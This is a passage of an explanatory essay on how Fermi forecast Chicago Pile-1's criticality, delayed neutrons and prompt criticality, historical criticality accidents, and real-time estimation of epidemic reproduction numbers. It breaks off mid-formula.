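The original plan was to build the pile in a forest outside Chicago, but labour troubles delayed construction there. Fermi told Arthur Compton, the physicist in charge of the project, that he could do the experiment safely in the city. Compton went through the analysis and agreed. He did not ask the university's president, because he thought the president could not judge the hazard independently and would have had to refuse. Compton's one reservation, which Anderson quotes, was that something unforeseen might happen at energies nobody had handled before. The daily measurements could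 not settle this, because they showed how close the pile was to the threshold but did not directly test how it would behave beyond that point.

Well before layer 56, the team slid strips of neutron-absorbing cadmium into slots in the graphite. Any one strip was enough to keep the finished pile below the threshold. They padlocked the strips in place, and only Anderson and Zinn, who led the two construction shifts, had keys. Once a day they carefully took the strips out, measured the neutrons and put the strips back.

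Anderson's shift finished layer 57 on the night of 1 December. He removed all the strips but one, and the count showed that the pile would become critical if he pulled out the last one. He was tempted, but Fermi had made him promise to take the measurement, lock everything up and go to bed.

The builders had already stacked enough material to sustain a reaction, but the cadmium strips kept the pile below the threshold. To cross it, somebody had to pull a strip out, and that person could stop after a few inches or push it back in.

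The next day about forty people gathered to watch. The physicist George Weil pulled the last strip out in stages. After each pull the counters sped up and then levelled off, as they should below the threshold. Levelling off took longer as k approached 1. Fermi worked out on a slide rule where each rise would stop and pointed to the place on the chart before the pen got there. He used each result to improve his next prediction.

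Late in the morning a safety rod slammed into the pile because someone had set its trip level too low, and Fermi suggested they break for lunch. In the middle of the afternoon he asked Weil to pull the control rod out another foot and told Compton that this time the trace would keep climbing. It did, and Fermi timed the rise over several minutes, found that it was exponential, and announced that the reaction was self-sustaining.

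With all the cadmium out, k was about 1.0006, and the intensity doubled only about once a minute because of delayed neutrons. The team let the power reach about half a watt. Fermi wrote that the automatic safety device then ended the run, but Anderson remembered Fermi waiting until the suspense was almost unbearable and then ordering the rod in.

The team had several independent ways to stop the reaction. Magnets held the safety rods outside the pile, and if the current failed, weights pulled the rods in within about two seconds. The detector circuits all ran through one line, so a break anywhere in it released the rods. Zinn stood by with a rope holding back another weighted rod, called "Zip". Three men waited above the pile with a cadmium solution to pour over it. According to the U.S. Department of Energy history, the physicist Norman Hilberry also stood with an axe beside a rope. In his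 interview for Voices of the Manhattan Project, Anderson called the axe a joke and said Zinn's rod was the serious safeguard.

Anderson also thought Fermi was putting on a show that day to demonstrate how thoroughly he understood the pile. The people who had built it expected no surprises and got none, which Anderson considered very rare for an experiment.

### What the forecast depended on

Fermi knew from theory which quantity would fall to zero at the threshold and how to remove the effect of the pile's growing size. The raw counts rose smoothly from 42 to 12,400, with nothing to mark a limit. Someone without the theory could have recorded them just as carefully and learned only that they were increasing.

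He also had a neutron source whose behaviour he understood. Without any source, a pile with k at 0.5 and one with k at 0.99 would look the same. An erratic source would have been almost as bad. If its output had doubled at layer 51, R²/A would have dropped from 25 to 12.5, and the pile would have seemed twice as close to the threshold as it was. His source, the spontaneous splitting of uranium, was extremely steady, and the correction for size accounted for the extra neutrons from each new layer.

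The pile grew in small steps, and only when people added to it. Near the end, each layer reduced R²/A by about five, so the team could take several measurements between "close" and "critical". If they had added ten layers at a time, a single step could have taken the pile from well below the threshold to well above it. They could also wait as long as they liked before adding the next layer, which gave Fermi time to finish his calculations, and they could undo a step by putting back a strip or removing some bricks.

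Finally, they could stop the reaction reliably, so the forecast did not have to be perfect. They had seen the cadmium work every day, when the count rose as they took the strips out and fell as they put them back. The badly set safety rod gave them one more test on the last morning, a few hours before they had to shut the pile down.

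## Delayed neutrons and the control of a reaction just past its threshold

Chicago Pile-1 doubled its power about once a minute at k = 1.0006. In a graphite pile, a neutron lasts about a thousandth of a second before a nucleus absorbs it. Without delayed neutrons, the power would therefore have doubled every 1.2 seconds, too fast for anyone to control by moving a rod by hand.

### Where the late neutrons come from

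Nearly all fission neutrons are prompt, meaning that they are emitted within about a hundred-trillionth of a second of the split. The rest are delayed and come from the fragments, which usually have too many neutrons for their charge. A fragment becomes more stable through beta decay, in which a neutron turns into a proton and the nucleus emits an electron. As Mumpower (2026) explains in *Nuclear fission*, a small fraction of these decays leave the new nucleus with enough energy to emit a neutron. It does so almost at once, so the delay is the wait for the beta decay.

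Physicists sort delayed neutrons into six groups by the half-life of the nuclei that produce them. In DOE's *Reactor Theory (Nuclear Parameters)* (1993), the half-lives range from 0.23 to 55.6 seconds, and the average delay is about 13 seconds. For uranium-235, delayed neutrons make up 0.65% of all neutrons from fission.

Physicists knew about the delay long before they had a reactor to control. Richard Roberts and his colleagues at the Carnegie Institution of Washington were looking for the neutrons that fission releases, but found them hard to pick out while a beam of other neutrons was hitting the uranium. So they looked for neutrons after switching the beam off, and early in 1939 they found some. The National Academies Press memoir *Richard Brooke Roberts* quotes his recollection that by March he was discussing piles with his brother, and that the delay "gave ample time for control".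 His brother drew up patent applications for a pile and its controls, but the brother's employer, RCA, was not interested.

### The reactor period

Engineers describe the speed of a reactor by its period, the time in which its power grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7. For k close to 1,

period = average neutron lifetime / (k − 1)

This is 1/g, the inverse of the growth rate, so the doubling time is about 0.69 times the period.

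*CANDU Fundamentals*, a training text for Canadian heavy-water reactors, works out the average lifetime for uranium-235 with prompt neutrons that last a thousandth of a second:

0.9935 × 0.001 s + 0.0065 × 13 s ≈ 0.085 s

Fewer than one in a hundred neutrons are delayed, but they account for almost 99% of the average generation time, making it about 85 times longer than it would be if all neutrons were prompt.

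At k = 1.0006, dividing 0.085 seconds by 0.0006 gives a period of about 140 seconds. With prompt neutrons alone, the period would be 1.7 seconds. In ten seconds, a short time for a person to notice something and act, the power would grow by 7% with the longer period and about 400-fold with the shorter one.

With a period of 140 seconds, the power doubles about every 98 seconds. Fermi reported faster growth for the real pile, with a doubling time of about a minute and a "relaxation time", his term for the period, of about two minutes. These two figures don't quite agree, since a two-minute period gives a doubling time of 83 seconds, but he was clearly rounding both.

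Most of the remaining difference comes from the averaging. As with Ebola cases, neutrons that arrive early count for more because they start multiplying sooner. Frigyes Reisch lists the shares and decay rates of all six groups in the European Nuclear Society's *Neutron Kinetics of the Chernobyl Accident*. A calculation that keeps the groups separate gives a period of 111 seconds and a doubling time of 77 seconds, which falls between Fermi's two figures.

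Growth was slower still near the threshold. Fermi found that with one of the cadmium strips a centimetre from its critical position, the period was about four hours. The formula gives a k about six millionths away from 1 for that period. To run the pile, his team pulled the last strip out, waited a few minutes for the power to reach the level they wanted, and pushed the strip back to about the critical position. After that they occasionally moved it a centimetre or two, mostly to make up for changes in atmospheric pressure. Fermi thought this was rather easy even without automatic controls, and he credited the delayed neutrons.

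### The prompt jump

Most neutrons last about a thousandth of a second, but a few arrive after many seconds, so the average lifetime of 0.085 seconds doesn't describe either kind. The average works reasonably well when k is only slightly above 1, but to see where it fails we have to follow the two kinds separately.

*CANDU Fundamentals* does this by imagining a reactor at k = 1 whose delayed neutrons suddenly stop. A population of 100 neutrons becomes 99.35 in the next generation, then 98.7, then 98. The prompt chain is dying out, and only the steady arrival of delayed neutrons keeps the reactor going. In other words, the prompt neutrons form a subcritical chain, and the delayed neutrons act as its outside source. If β is the delayed share, the multiplication factor of the prompt chain is

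k(prompt) = k × (1 − β)

At k = 1, the multiplication factor for prompt neutrons alone is 0.9935. Using this value for k in the formula for subcritical multiplication, 1/(1 − k), gives an amplification of about 154. Each delayed neutron therefore starts a short chain of about 154 neutrons, and the fissions they cause produce on average one new delayed neutron, so the power stays level.

Now suppose someone pulls out a rod and k rises suddenly to 1.0006. The delayed neutrons that arrive over the next moment come from fissions that happened seconds earlier, at the old power, so their supply has hardly changed. But k(prompt) has risen to 0.9941, and the amplification has risen from 154 to 169. The power therefore rises by about 10% within a fraction of a second, which is called the prompt jump. The slower growth follows as the extra fissions produce extra fragments, which release neutrons seconds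 later.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Kinetics* gives the size of the jump as a factor of β/(β − (k − 1)). Before the slow growth begins, the power nearly doubles if k − 1 is 0.003 and rises thirteenfold if it is 0.006.

Leaving out the prompt jump can be misleading even when k is only slightly above 1. BYU's *Nuclear Reactor Theory IV*, a set of lecture notes, compares one second of growth at k = 1.001 with and without delayed neutrons. The power rises 117-fold without them and, according to the average-lifetime formula, by 1.2% with them. Delayed neutrons do slow the growth greatly, but the formula omits the prompt jump, which alone would add about 18% in that second for a reactor that had been running steadily.

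A better formula for the slow growth after the jump appears in the *Supplement to Chapter 8 of Reactor Theory Fundamentals* (2004). It amounts to

period = average delay × (β − (k − 1)) / (k − 1)

When k − 1 is tiny, this formula gives almost the same period as the average-lifetime formula. As k − 1 approaches β, the period it gives shrinks towards zero, while the average-lifetime formula still gives 13 seconds. The new formula also fails very close to that point, because growth becomes so fast that the lifetime of the prompt neutrons starts to matter.

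### The second threshold

When k(prompt) reaches 1, the prompt chain can sustain itself without a source. For uranium-235, this happens at k = 1/0.9935, or about 1.0065. The reactor is then prompt critical, and at any higher k its power grows even without delayed neutrons. The first threshold is also a multiplication factor of 1, but for prompt and delayed neutrons together.

Engineers use the distance between the two thresholds as a unit. They call an excess equal to the delayed share one dollar, and a hundredth of that a cent. At its most reactive, Chicago Pile-1 was about nine cents above the first threshold.

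The table below shows how the period changes over this range. The second column uses the average lifetime. The last two columns come from the full calculation with Reisch's six groups, for prompt neutron lifetimes of a thousandth and a millionth of a second. MIT OpenCourseWare lists these as typical values for heavy-water reactors and for fast reactors, which do not slow their neutrons down, respectively. The delayed share is the same throughout so that the columns can be compared.

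| Excess, k − 1 | Period from the average lifetime | Full calculation, prompt lifetime 0.001 s | Full calculation, prompt lifetime 0.000001 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0006 | 142 s | 111 s | 109 s |
| 0.003 | 28 s | 7.9 s | 7.1 s |
| 0.005 | 17 s | 2.0 s | 1.2 s |
| 0.006 | 14 s | 1.1 s | 0.25 s |
| 0.0065 | 13 s | 0.83 s | 0.02 s |
| 0.007 | 12 s | 0.65 s | 0.002 s |
| 0.010 | 8.5 s | 0.25 s | 0.0003 s |

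In the top row, making the prompt neutrons a thousand times faster changes the period by only two seconds, because the delayed neutrons still limit how fast the reaction grows. In the bottom row, the same change shortens the period by a factor of nearly a thousand.

DOE points out that neutron behavior does not change dramatically at prompt critical, and that the period changes in a regular way on both sides of it. The third column shows no abrupt change between 0.006 and 0.007, but in the fourth column the same small step shortens the period more than a hundredfold. Prompt critical therefore looks more abrupt the faster the prompt neutrons are relative to the delayed ones. But even in the third column, the reaction is beyond manual control well before prompt critical, when the power is growing by a factor of e every second or two.

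Someone who had studied a reactor only at small excesses could badly misjudge how fast it would grow at larger ones. Fermi found that the period was inversely proportional to the distance of a strip from its critical position. The pile's period was 111 seconds at an excess of 0.0006, so extending that rule to 0.007 gives 9.5 seconds. The full calculation gives 0.65 seconds, and in a fast reactor the period would be a five-hundredth of a second. Even with good measurements at small excesses, avoiding this error requires knowing that the slow growth depends on a separate group of neutrons, and how large that group is.

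With that knowledge, an operator can use the period as a warning, measuring it to calculate the excess and the margin left before prompt critical. A period of 111 seconds means that more than 90% of the margin is left, and a period of eight seconds means that nearly half of it is gone. Like the forecasts for Chicago Pile-1, this calculation works only if k rises in small steps.

The margin also depends on the fuel. DOE gives a delayed share of 0.20% for plutonium-239, less than a third of the figure for uranium-235. At k = 1.003, a uranium-235 reactor would have a period of about eight seconds, while one running purely on plutonium-239 would already be past prompt critical. Ordinary power reactors make plutonium as they run, and the delayed share in a typical core can fall from 0.70% to 0.55% over its life. A value of k that was safe when the fuel was new is then closer to prompt critical.

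Chicago Pile-1's multiplication factor was 1.0006 with all the cadmium out, so pulling the rod further could not have raised it. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an essay on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, stresses how narrow the margin is but mistakenly credits Fermi with stopping at 1.0006 instead of having the rod pulled out further. To reach prompt critical, the team would have had to add several more layers of uranium and graphite. They were protected mainly because they had stopped building one layer past the first threshold.

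The essay also overstates the margin by describing it as the difference between a reactor and a nuclear explosion. Just past prompt critical, a graphite pile would have had a period of more than half a second. Growth that fast is enough to wreck the pile and irradiate the people nearby, but an atomic bomb goes through its generations about a hundred thousand times faster.

Besides delayed neutrons, most reactor designs have another protection that needs no operator, because k falls as the fuel heats up. In some research reactors, called TRIGAs, the fuel makes this effect so strong and quick that operators deliberately send them past prompt critical to produce short pulses of power, according to IAEA training material. The heat of the reaction brings k back down and ends the pulse, so no rod has to move in time to stop it.

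### When a slow step sets the pace

In a reactor, one fission can lead to the next quickly, through prompt neutrons, or slowly, through delayed neutrons. Delayed neutrons limit how fast the reaction grows only while prompt neutrons alone cannot sustain it. Past prompt critical, delayed neutrons still arrive in the same proportion, but prompt neutrons alone can make the reaction grow.

The same thing can happen in other multiplying processes. Imagine a disease that each patient passes to 0.9 other people after a week and, as a long-term carrier, to another 0.3 after 100 weeks. The total k is 1.2, and cases double about every 16 months. Then people start to mix a little more, and the number each patient infects after a week rises from 0.9 to 1.1. Total k rises by only a sixth, to 1.4, but cases now double every seven weeks. Years of case counts from before the change would not have shown that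 this could happen. Health officials could have foreseen it by counting early and late infections separately, because they would have seen that early infections alone were already close to one per patient.

Whether growth is slow enough to control depends on how fast the controller can respond. The control engineer Gunter Stein illustrates this in *Respect the Unstable* (2003) with a broomstick balanced on end. A long stick falls slowly enough for a person to correct it by hand, but a shorter one falls faster, and Stein calculates that balancing it becomes much harder below about a foot and a half. Delayed neutrons slow the growth of a reaction, as a longer stick slows the fall, and so give the operator more time to respond. A faster control system can balance a shorter stick, but every system has a limit. Past prompt critical, the reactor's period can become shorter than the time any mechanical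 control rod needs to move.

A slow step limits the speed of growth much more reliably if every event has to go through it. If nobody with a certain disease could infect others during the first week, no generation could be shorter than a week, however large k became. Delayed neutrons don't set such a limit, because more than 99% of neutrons bypass the delay. *Delayed Neutrons* (Pesce, 2026) compares them to the months that AI companies spend on training runs and the years it takes to build chip plants. How far that comparison holds depends on whether AI progress has to go through those steps or could sustain itself by a faster route.

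## Criticality accidents and working close to a threshold

Fermi's team approached the threshold by adding layers that each raised k only a little. Later experimenters used plutonium and enriched uranium, in which a few kilograms can sustain a reaction and a single brick can carry an assembly past both thresholds at once. *A Review of Criticality Accidents 2000 Revision* (McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues, 2000) describes 60 accidental chain reactions, leaving out those in large power reactors. Of these, 38 happened in critical experiments and research reactors, where people meant to work near the threshold, and 22 happened in plants that processed uranium or plutonium, where nobody meant to go near it. Twenty-one people died, nine of them in the plants.

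All but one of the 22 plant accidents involved liquids. A liquid takes the shape of its vessel, and shape affects k by changing how many neutrons escape. None of the accidents happened in storage or transport, and none resulted from equipment failure alone. Each had several causes, and McLaughlin and colleagues found that human error was the dominant one throughout.

### Two deaths from one core

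On 21 August 1945 the physicist Harry Daghlian was stacking tungsten carbide bricks around a 6.2-kilogram plutonium sphere at Los Alamos. The bricks reflected escaping neutrons back into the metal, so each one raised k. According to the accident report, quoted in *The Third Core's Revenge* (Wellerstein, 2013), Daghlian was holding a brick over the stack when his instruments showed that adding it would make the assembly supercritical. As he drew his hand back, the brick slipped and landed on the centre of the stack.

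That brick weighed 4.4 kilograms, less than 2% of the reflector, but it took the assembly past prompt critical, where prompt neutrons alone sustain the reaction. Daghlian saw a blue glow, pushed the brick off and took the stack apart. He died 28 days later. The instrument warning was correct and he acted on it, but that meant moving a heavy brick by hand above a nearly critical core.

Louis Slotin helped write the report on that accident, and nine months later he had a fatal accident with the same core. *Lessons Learned from Early Criticality Accidents* (Malenfant, 1996) reprints a statement by the physicist Raemer Schreiber, who was in the room. On 21 May 1946 a colleague asked Slotin to demonstrate a critical assembly, and Slotin said he could do one "in about two minutes". Schreiber joked that he would leave if it took two minutes but stay if it took half an hour.

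Slotin was lowering a beryllium shell over the core, with one edge resting on a screwdriver, when the screwdriver slipped and the shell closed. A guard, Patrick Cleary, gave a different account in the Los Alamos Historical Society's *The Slotin Accident*. He remembered Slotin using the screwdriver to pry the two halves apart and remove a spacer when the lower half tilted and all the spacers fell out. In both accounts, the core stayed below the threshold only while a person held a small gap open.

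Counters and chart recorders were running. Schreiber expected a slow approach and had turned to other work, but within two or three minutes he saw a blue flash and felt a wave of heat. He thought the flash lasted no more than a few tenths of a second before Slotin flipped the shell off. Slotin died nine days later, and the seven others present survived.

Later calculations are consistent with an excess of about ten cents past prompt critical, which for plutonium is only 0.0002 in k. If each neutron lasted a hundred-millionth of a second, as in a bomb, the number of fissions doubled about every 35 millionths of a second, too fast for anyone to stop by hand. The growth stopped within a few thousandths of a second because the metal heated up and expanded, which let more neutrons escape. The reaction then continued at a lower level until Slotin removed the shell, and by acting quickly he reduced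 the dose to everyone in the room.

Schreiber concluded that the number of neutrons had risen too fast for any monitor-triggered safety device he had seen at Los Alamos. He also pointed out that Slotin had nominally followed the rules. After Daghlian's death the laboratory had banned doing hazardous experiments alone. Several people were with Slotin, but none of them objected to his method. Schreiber proposed that anyone who stopped being nervous about the work should move to another job.

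### Seven batches at Tokaimura

Daghlian and Slotin knew they were close to the threshold, but the three workers who crossed it at a fuel plant in Tokaimura, Japan, on 30 September 1999 had no instrument that could have shown how close they were. They were dissolving 16.8 kilograms of uranium, enriched to 18.8% uranium-235, in seven batches of 2.4 kilograms. McLaughlin and colleagues explain that the plant's licence called for storing the solution in narrow columns. So many neutrons escape from a narrow column that all 45 litres would have stayed far below the threshold.

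The columns were awkward to empty because their drain was only about ten centimetres above the floor, so the workers instead poured the solution into a tank 45 centimetres wide, which had a stirrer and was easier to drain. They added four batches on the first day and two more the next morning. The radiation alarms sounded at about 10:35, when they had poured in nearly all of the seventh batch.

A neutron source and a counter beside the tank could have shown that it was approaching criticality, as the foils did in Chicago, although the forecast would have been rough because each step added a whole batch. But the licence stated that a criticality accident was not a credible event, so the plant had no neutron detectors and no plan for stopping a reaction.

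The first burst probably went past prompt critical. Heat and gas bubbles thinned the solution and brought k back down, but the reaction continued at a lower power, which fell by only about half over the next 17 hours. The first burst accounted for perhaps 2 or 3% of all the fissions. Water in a cooling jacket around the tank was reflecting neutrons back into the solution, so crews working in short shifts drained the jacket. This ended the reaction about 20 hours after the alarm. Two of the workers died, one after 82 days and the other after 210.

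### When heat lowers k, and when it raises it

In all three accidents the growth stopped without human help, because the energy of the reaction lowered k. A simple model shows how much energy such a burst releases. Suppose k starts above prompt critical by an excess x, and each unit of energy lowers k by b. The power rises until the burst has released x/b, which brings k back to prompt critical. The power is then at its peak, and about as much energy again comes out as it falls. The total is

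E = 2x/b

The formula does not include the neutron lifetime. A shorter lifetime makes the burst briefer and its peak higher, but does not change the total energy.

The sign of the feedback matters more than the size of the initial excess. Suppose that the excess, x, is 0.0002 and each megajoule lowers k by 0.0001. The burst releases four megajoules. With ten times the excess it releases 40, which is much worse but still finite. Now suppose that each megajoule *raises* k by 0.0001. After 40 megajoules, the excess has grown from 0.0002 to 0.0042, and the power is growing 21 times as fast as at the start. Starting at 0.00002 instead hardly helps, because the excess still reaches 0.0040 after 40 megajoules. The growth is faster than exponential, and it ends only when something outside the model stops it, such as the destruction of the reactor.

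The deliberate pulses of TRIGA reactors depend on feedback that slows the reaction as the fuel heats up. In tests in 1963 and 1964, American engineers twice tried to destroy a small reactor core by making its power grow by a factor of e in about two milliseconds. They failed, largely because uranium-238 absorbs more neutrons when it is hot. Only one or two of the several hundred fuel pins cracked.

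Favourable feedback also has to act quickly enough. In Godiva, a bare uranium sphere that Los Alamos used to make short bursts, the metal could not expand fast enough to keep up with the heating once the sphere was more than four or five cents past prompt critical. At ten or eleven cents, the shock began to damage it. The engineers who destroyed an earlier test core had predicted the size of the burst well, but they had not foreseen the pulse of steam pressure that wrecked the core about 15 milliseconds after the burst ended.

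At Chernobyl, on 26 April 1986, boiling raised k. The reactor used graphite to slow neutrons and water to carry away heat. The water also absorbed some neutrons, so when it turned to steam, more neutrons were left to split uranium, and the extra fissions boiled more water. Hotter fuel lowered k there too, but the operators were running a test at low power, where boiling had a stronger effect. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, the control rods at first raised k further, because graphite sections at their lower ends pushed water out of the bottom of the core before the absorbing sections arrived. The rods needed nearly 20 seconds to go all the way in, but the power ran away within a few seconds.

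### Why engineers came to rely on margins

Daghlian and the Chernobyl operators were trying to move away from danger when they raised k. The same thing happened in some less famous accidents. At Los Alamos in 1951, a shutdown mechanism lifted one of two uranium cylinders out of a water tank, and the motion swung them closer together. At Oak Ridge in 1956, a cadmium sheet fell into a shallow tank of uranium solution to stop the reaction, but it probably set off waves that briefly made the liquid deeper. In that tank, one millimetre of depth separated the ordinary threshold from prompt critical. Responding to a warning means changing the system, and very near a threshold, even a change meant to reduce the danger can push the system across it.

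After Slotin's accident, Los Alamos stopped assembling critical experiments by hand. *Criticality Experiments with Fast 25 and 49 Metal and Hydride Systems* (Hutchinson, Alwin and colleagues, 2021) lists the rules that followed. Experimenters had to predict the critical point from measurements below it, bring the parts together slowly enough for a person to react, and have two independent devices that could stop the reaction. They also had to work by remote control unless it would take several independent and improbable accidents at once to make the assembly critical. Engineers now call this last condition the double contingency principle, which in its usual form requires that no single error be enough to cause criticality.

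Processing plants could not keep every worker a quarter of a mile from every tank, so they relied more on the shape of their vessels. Before the first Soviet accident, in 1953, nearly all Soviet process vessels were wide enough to become critical. By 1968 the plants had replaced more than 95% of them with safer shapes. Around 1960, the United States and the Soviet Union were each having about one plant accident a year. From the mid-1960s the rate was about one every ten years. McLaughlin and colleagues also credit specialist staff, written standards and more attention from managers. These changes came in together, so no one can tell from the record how much each contributed.

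A vessel shape that keeps k low works without anyone watching a counter or reacting in time. But people can lose this safety margin without noticing. At a plant in Novosibirsk, workers stored waste solution in flat tanks designed to be ten centimetres thick. Over the years the walls bulged until the tanks were more than 13 centimetres thick in places, and a uranium crust built up inside. The plant had also switched to more highly enriched uranium than the tanks were approved for. In May 1997 the tanks became critical six times in about 26 hours, though nobody was hurt.

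Double contingency has a similar weakness, because it assumes that the errors are independent. If two errors each have a one-in-a-thousand chance, both should happen together once in a million. But if the first error makes the second likely, the combined chance is closer to one in a thousand. At Tokaimura, the small batches and the narrow columns were separate protections, and the workers removed both with the single decision to collect all the batches in the wide tank.

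Warnings were still useful, mostly after the threshold had been crossed. Most of the plant accidents continued after the first burst, so an alarm that prompted people to evacuate could protect them from the rest. At the Mayak plant in the Urals in 1962, workers fled to a tunnel after the first burst in a plutonium vessel. Two more bursts followed within two hours, and the last was the largest, but nobody received a significant dose.

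### The experiments that ended safely

A list of accidents is little help in estimating how often such work goes wrong, because it leaves out the experiments that went well. Cold War Patriots' *Nuclear Criticalities at DOE Facilities* reports more than 1,700 experiments at one laboratory alone, at Rocky Flats in Colorado, and none of them is among the 60 accidents. But 1,700 experiments could easily pass without an accident even if the risk were one in a thousand per experiment, so this record doesn't show that the experimenters had made accidents impossible.

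The later record at Los Alamos is more informative because accidents continued there. Between 1951 and 1962, the laboratory's remotely operated assemblies had seven accidental bursts, one of which wrecked Godiva. *Lest We Forget*, a letter to the editor of the Los Alamos Daily Post, reports that experiments at the remote site injured nobody and that the site went 25 years without a disabling injury of any kind. Forecasts and shutdown devices failed to prevent the seven bursts, but distance kept people safe. According to Hutchinson and colleagues, only one experimental accident in the United States has been fatal since the new rules. In 1961, it killed three men who were working by hand on a small reactor in Idaho.

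A similar accident killed an experienced researcher in the closed Russian city of Sarov in 1997, 52 years after Daghlian's death. The researcher was working alone and by hand when a piece of copper reflector slipped onto a uranium assembly.

The safe experiments also show that people can work very close to a threshold, and even cross it on purpose, if they take small steps and measure as they go, as Fermi did. Slotin was holding a gap open by hand, and when it closed, the core went past prompt critical in a single step, so measurements could not protect him.

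## Estimating an epidemic's reproduction number while it spreads

Fermi could stop adding layers, wait for a steady count and work out how far his pile was from the threshold. Epidemiologists have to estimate the same quantity while the disease keeps spreading, using reports of infections that happened days or weeks earlier.

The reproduction number has two versions. The basic reproduction number, R₀, is the average number of people each infected person would infect if nobody were immune and nobody took precautions. The effective reproduction number, R, is the average under current conditions, so it changes with immunity, behaviour and public health measures. If R₀ is 3 and 60% of people are immune, R is about 1.2 even if nobody takes precautions.

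### The renewal equation

People who catch a disease today catch it from people who were infected over the past days or weeks. The renewal equation adds up these contributions:

I(t) = R(t) × [w₁ × I(t−1) + w₂ × I(t−2) + w₃ × I(t−3) + …]

Here I(t) is the number of new infections on day t. Each weight w is the share of a person's transmission that happens a given number of days after they were infected, so the weights add up to 1 and give the distribution of generation times.

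To estimate R, epidemiologists rearrange the equation and divide today's infections by the weighted sum. Suppose 20% of transmission happens one day after infection, 50% after two days and 30% after three. If there were 150 infections yesterday, 120 the day before and 100 the day before that, the weighted sum is 30 + 60 + 30 = 120. If 180 people are infected today, R is 180/120, or 1.5.

This is the core of a widely used method that Anne Cori and colleagues published in 2013. *Practical considerations for measuring the effective reproductive number, Rt* (Gostic, McGough and colleagues, 2020) tested the method on a simulated epidemic in which R fell from 2 to 0.8 and then rose to 1.15. The method followed even these sudden changes accurately when given the true infection dates and the correct weights, neither of which is available in a real epidemic.

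### What the growth rate leaves open

If every generation takes exactly T days, the renewal equation reduces to the earlier formula for the doubling time, D, which can be rearranged as

R = 2^(T/D)

If cases double every three days, R is about 3.2 with a generation time of five days and about 5 with a generation time of seven. The doubling time comes from case counts, although early counts can be misleading, as British advisers found in 2020. Case counts don't give the generation time, which usually comes from studies of who infected whom.

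| Trend in infections | R if T is 5 days | R if T is 7 days |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 3 days | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Doubling every 7 days | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Doubling every 30 days | 1.12 | 1.18 |
| Steady | 1 | 1 |
| Halving every 7 days | 0.61 | 0.50 |

Assuming a generation time that is too long pushes the estimate of R further from 1, whether R is above or below 1, and assuming one that is too short pulls the estimate towards 1. The error is therefore smallest when R is close to 1, and a wrong generation time cannot by itself make a steadily growing epidemic look like a shrinking one. But it can easily distort comparisons between diseases. In Swiss wastewater data from the winter of 2023/24, R peaked at 1.41 to 1.47 for respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) and at 1.14 to 1.19 for the COVID-19 virus. Lison, McLeod and colleagues (2026), in *Real-time estimation of pathogen transmission dynamics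 from wastewater*, think this difference mostly reflects the longer generation time they assumed for RSV, because the two viruses' growth rates were similar.

### Late and missing reports

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) estimates R from visits to hospital emergency departments. Figures in CDC's *Behind the Model* imply that COVID-19 patients who make such a visit do so an average of 8.4 days after infection, and that about half of this delay comes before symptoms start. A generation of COVID-19 takes only 2.9 days on average, so by the time of the visit the virus has gone through nearly three more generations. If R is 1.5, daily infections have more than tripled by then.

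Analysts therefore have to work backwards from reports to infections. One common method subtracts from each report date a random delay drawn from the known distribution of delays. Gostic and colleagues show that this makes infections look more spread out in time than they were. They imagine 1,000 people who all catch a disease on day 100 and whose cases are reported over many days. Subtracting random delays spreads the dates out further, because some people who had a long delay get a short one subtracted, and some who had a short delay get a long one subtracted. If the delays have a standard deviation of five days, the estimated infection dates have a standard deviation of about seven days, when it should be zero.

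Subtracting the average delay from the date of every case is better because it adds no further blurring, but it does not remove the blurring that the delays have already caused. With either method, a sudden fall in R looks gradual and can seem to begin before the measure that caused it. The errors are larger for deaths than for cases because the delay before a death is longer and more variable.

Gostic and colleagues got the best results from deconvolution, which searches for the infection curve that would produce the observed reports after the delays. But deconvolution needs an accurate distribution of delays. Some newer models avoid this separate step by estimating infections, delays and R together.

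Another problem is that many reports for the most recent days have not arrived yet. Suppose that true daily visits are 400, 440 and 484, but the agency has received only 90%, 70% and 40% of the reports. It sees 360, 308 and 194 visits, so a growing outbreak appears to be declining rapidly. Nowcasting corrects for this by using past reporting patterns. If 40% of reports usually arrive by the first day, the agency divides 194 by 0.4 and gets about 484. But if a holiday has slowed reporting and only 30% have arrived, the same correction gives 363, and the outbreak still seems to be declining.

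Nowcasting can only fill in hospital visits that have already happened. Most people who caught the virus yesterday have no symptoms yet, so hospitals have no record of them, and any estimate of R for yesterday is largely an extrapolation.

### Changes in testing and the choice of a smoothing window

Health agencies can miss most infections and still estimate R correctly. If they find one infection in ten, both today's infections and the weighted sum of past infections they divide by are ten times too small, so the error cancels as long as the share they find stays the same. If testing expands so that agencies find twice the share they found a generation earlier, the estimate doubles, and a true R of 0.8 looks like 1.6. The estimate recovers once testing has been stable for a few generations, but by then officials may have responded to growth that was not happening.

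No statistical method can remove this error unless someone has recorded how testing changed. Gostic and colleagues therefore recommend surveillance with fixed testing rules. CDC uses emergency visits because it considers the share of infections they capture one of the most stable available, though a more severe variant could still change that share.

Daily counts also fluctuate, partly because people seek care and laboratories file reports less often at weekends. To smooth out these fluctuations, analysts estimate a single R over a window of several days, usually seven. This delays the detection of changes. If R jumps overnight from 0.8 to 1.2, a seven-day average passes 1 only on the fourth day. Many analysts assign the result to the last day of the window, which makes it look more current than it is. Gostic and colleagues recommend assigning it to the middle day and accepting that the last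 few days have no estimate.

### Chance in small outbreaks

If infections are independent random events, the standard error of R is R divided by the square root of the number of cases in the window. With 25 cases and an estimate of 1.1, the 95% interval runs from about 0.7 to 1.5. Distinguishing 1.1 from 1 with 95% confidence takes about 465 cases.

Standard estimates of R are less precise than they appear, because infections come in clusters. One person at a crowded wedding may infect thirty others while most patients infect nobody. In *Unjustified Poisson assumptions lead to overconfident estimates of the effective reproductive number*, Němcová, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) simulated outbreaks with different amounts of extra variation in case counts and analysed them with the standard method, which assumes none. The method's 90% intervals contained the true R 82% of the time when the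 variance was 1.5 times what it assumed, and only 50% of the time when the variance was six times as large. With six times the variance, distinguishing an R of 1.1 from 1 would take about 2,800 cases, instead of 465 under the standard assumption. When the researchers corrected the intervals for real data on Ebola in Guinea, influenza in the US military and COVID-19 in Austria, many periods that had seemed to show clear growth or decline became uncertain.

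An outbreak can also die out by chance when R is above 1. Let q be the probability that a chain of infections started by one person eventually ends. For that to happen, every chain started by the people they infect must end too. If the number each person infects follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for independent random events, this gives

q = e^(−R(1 − q))

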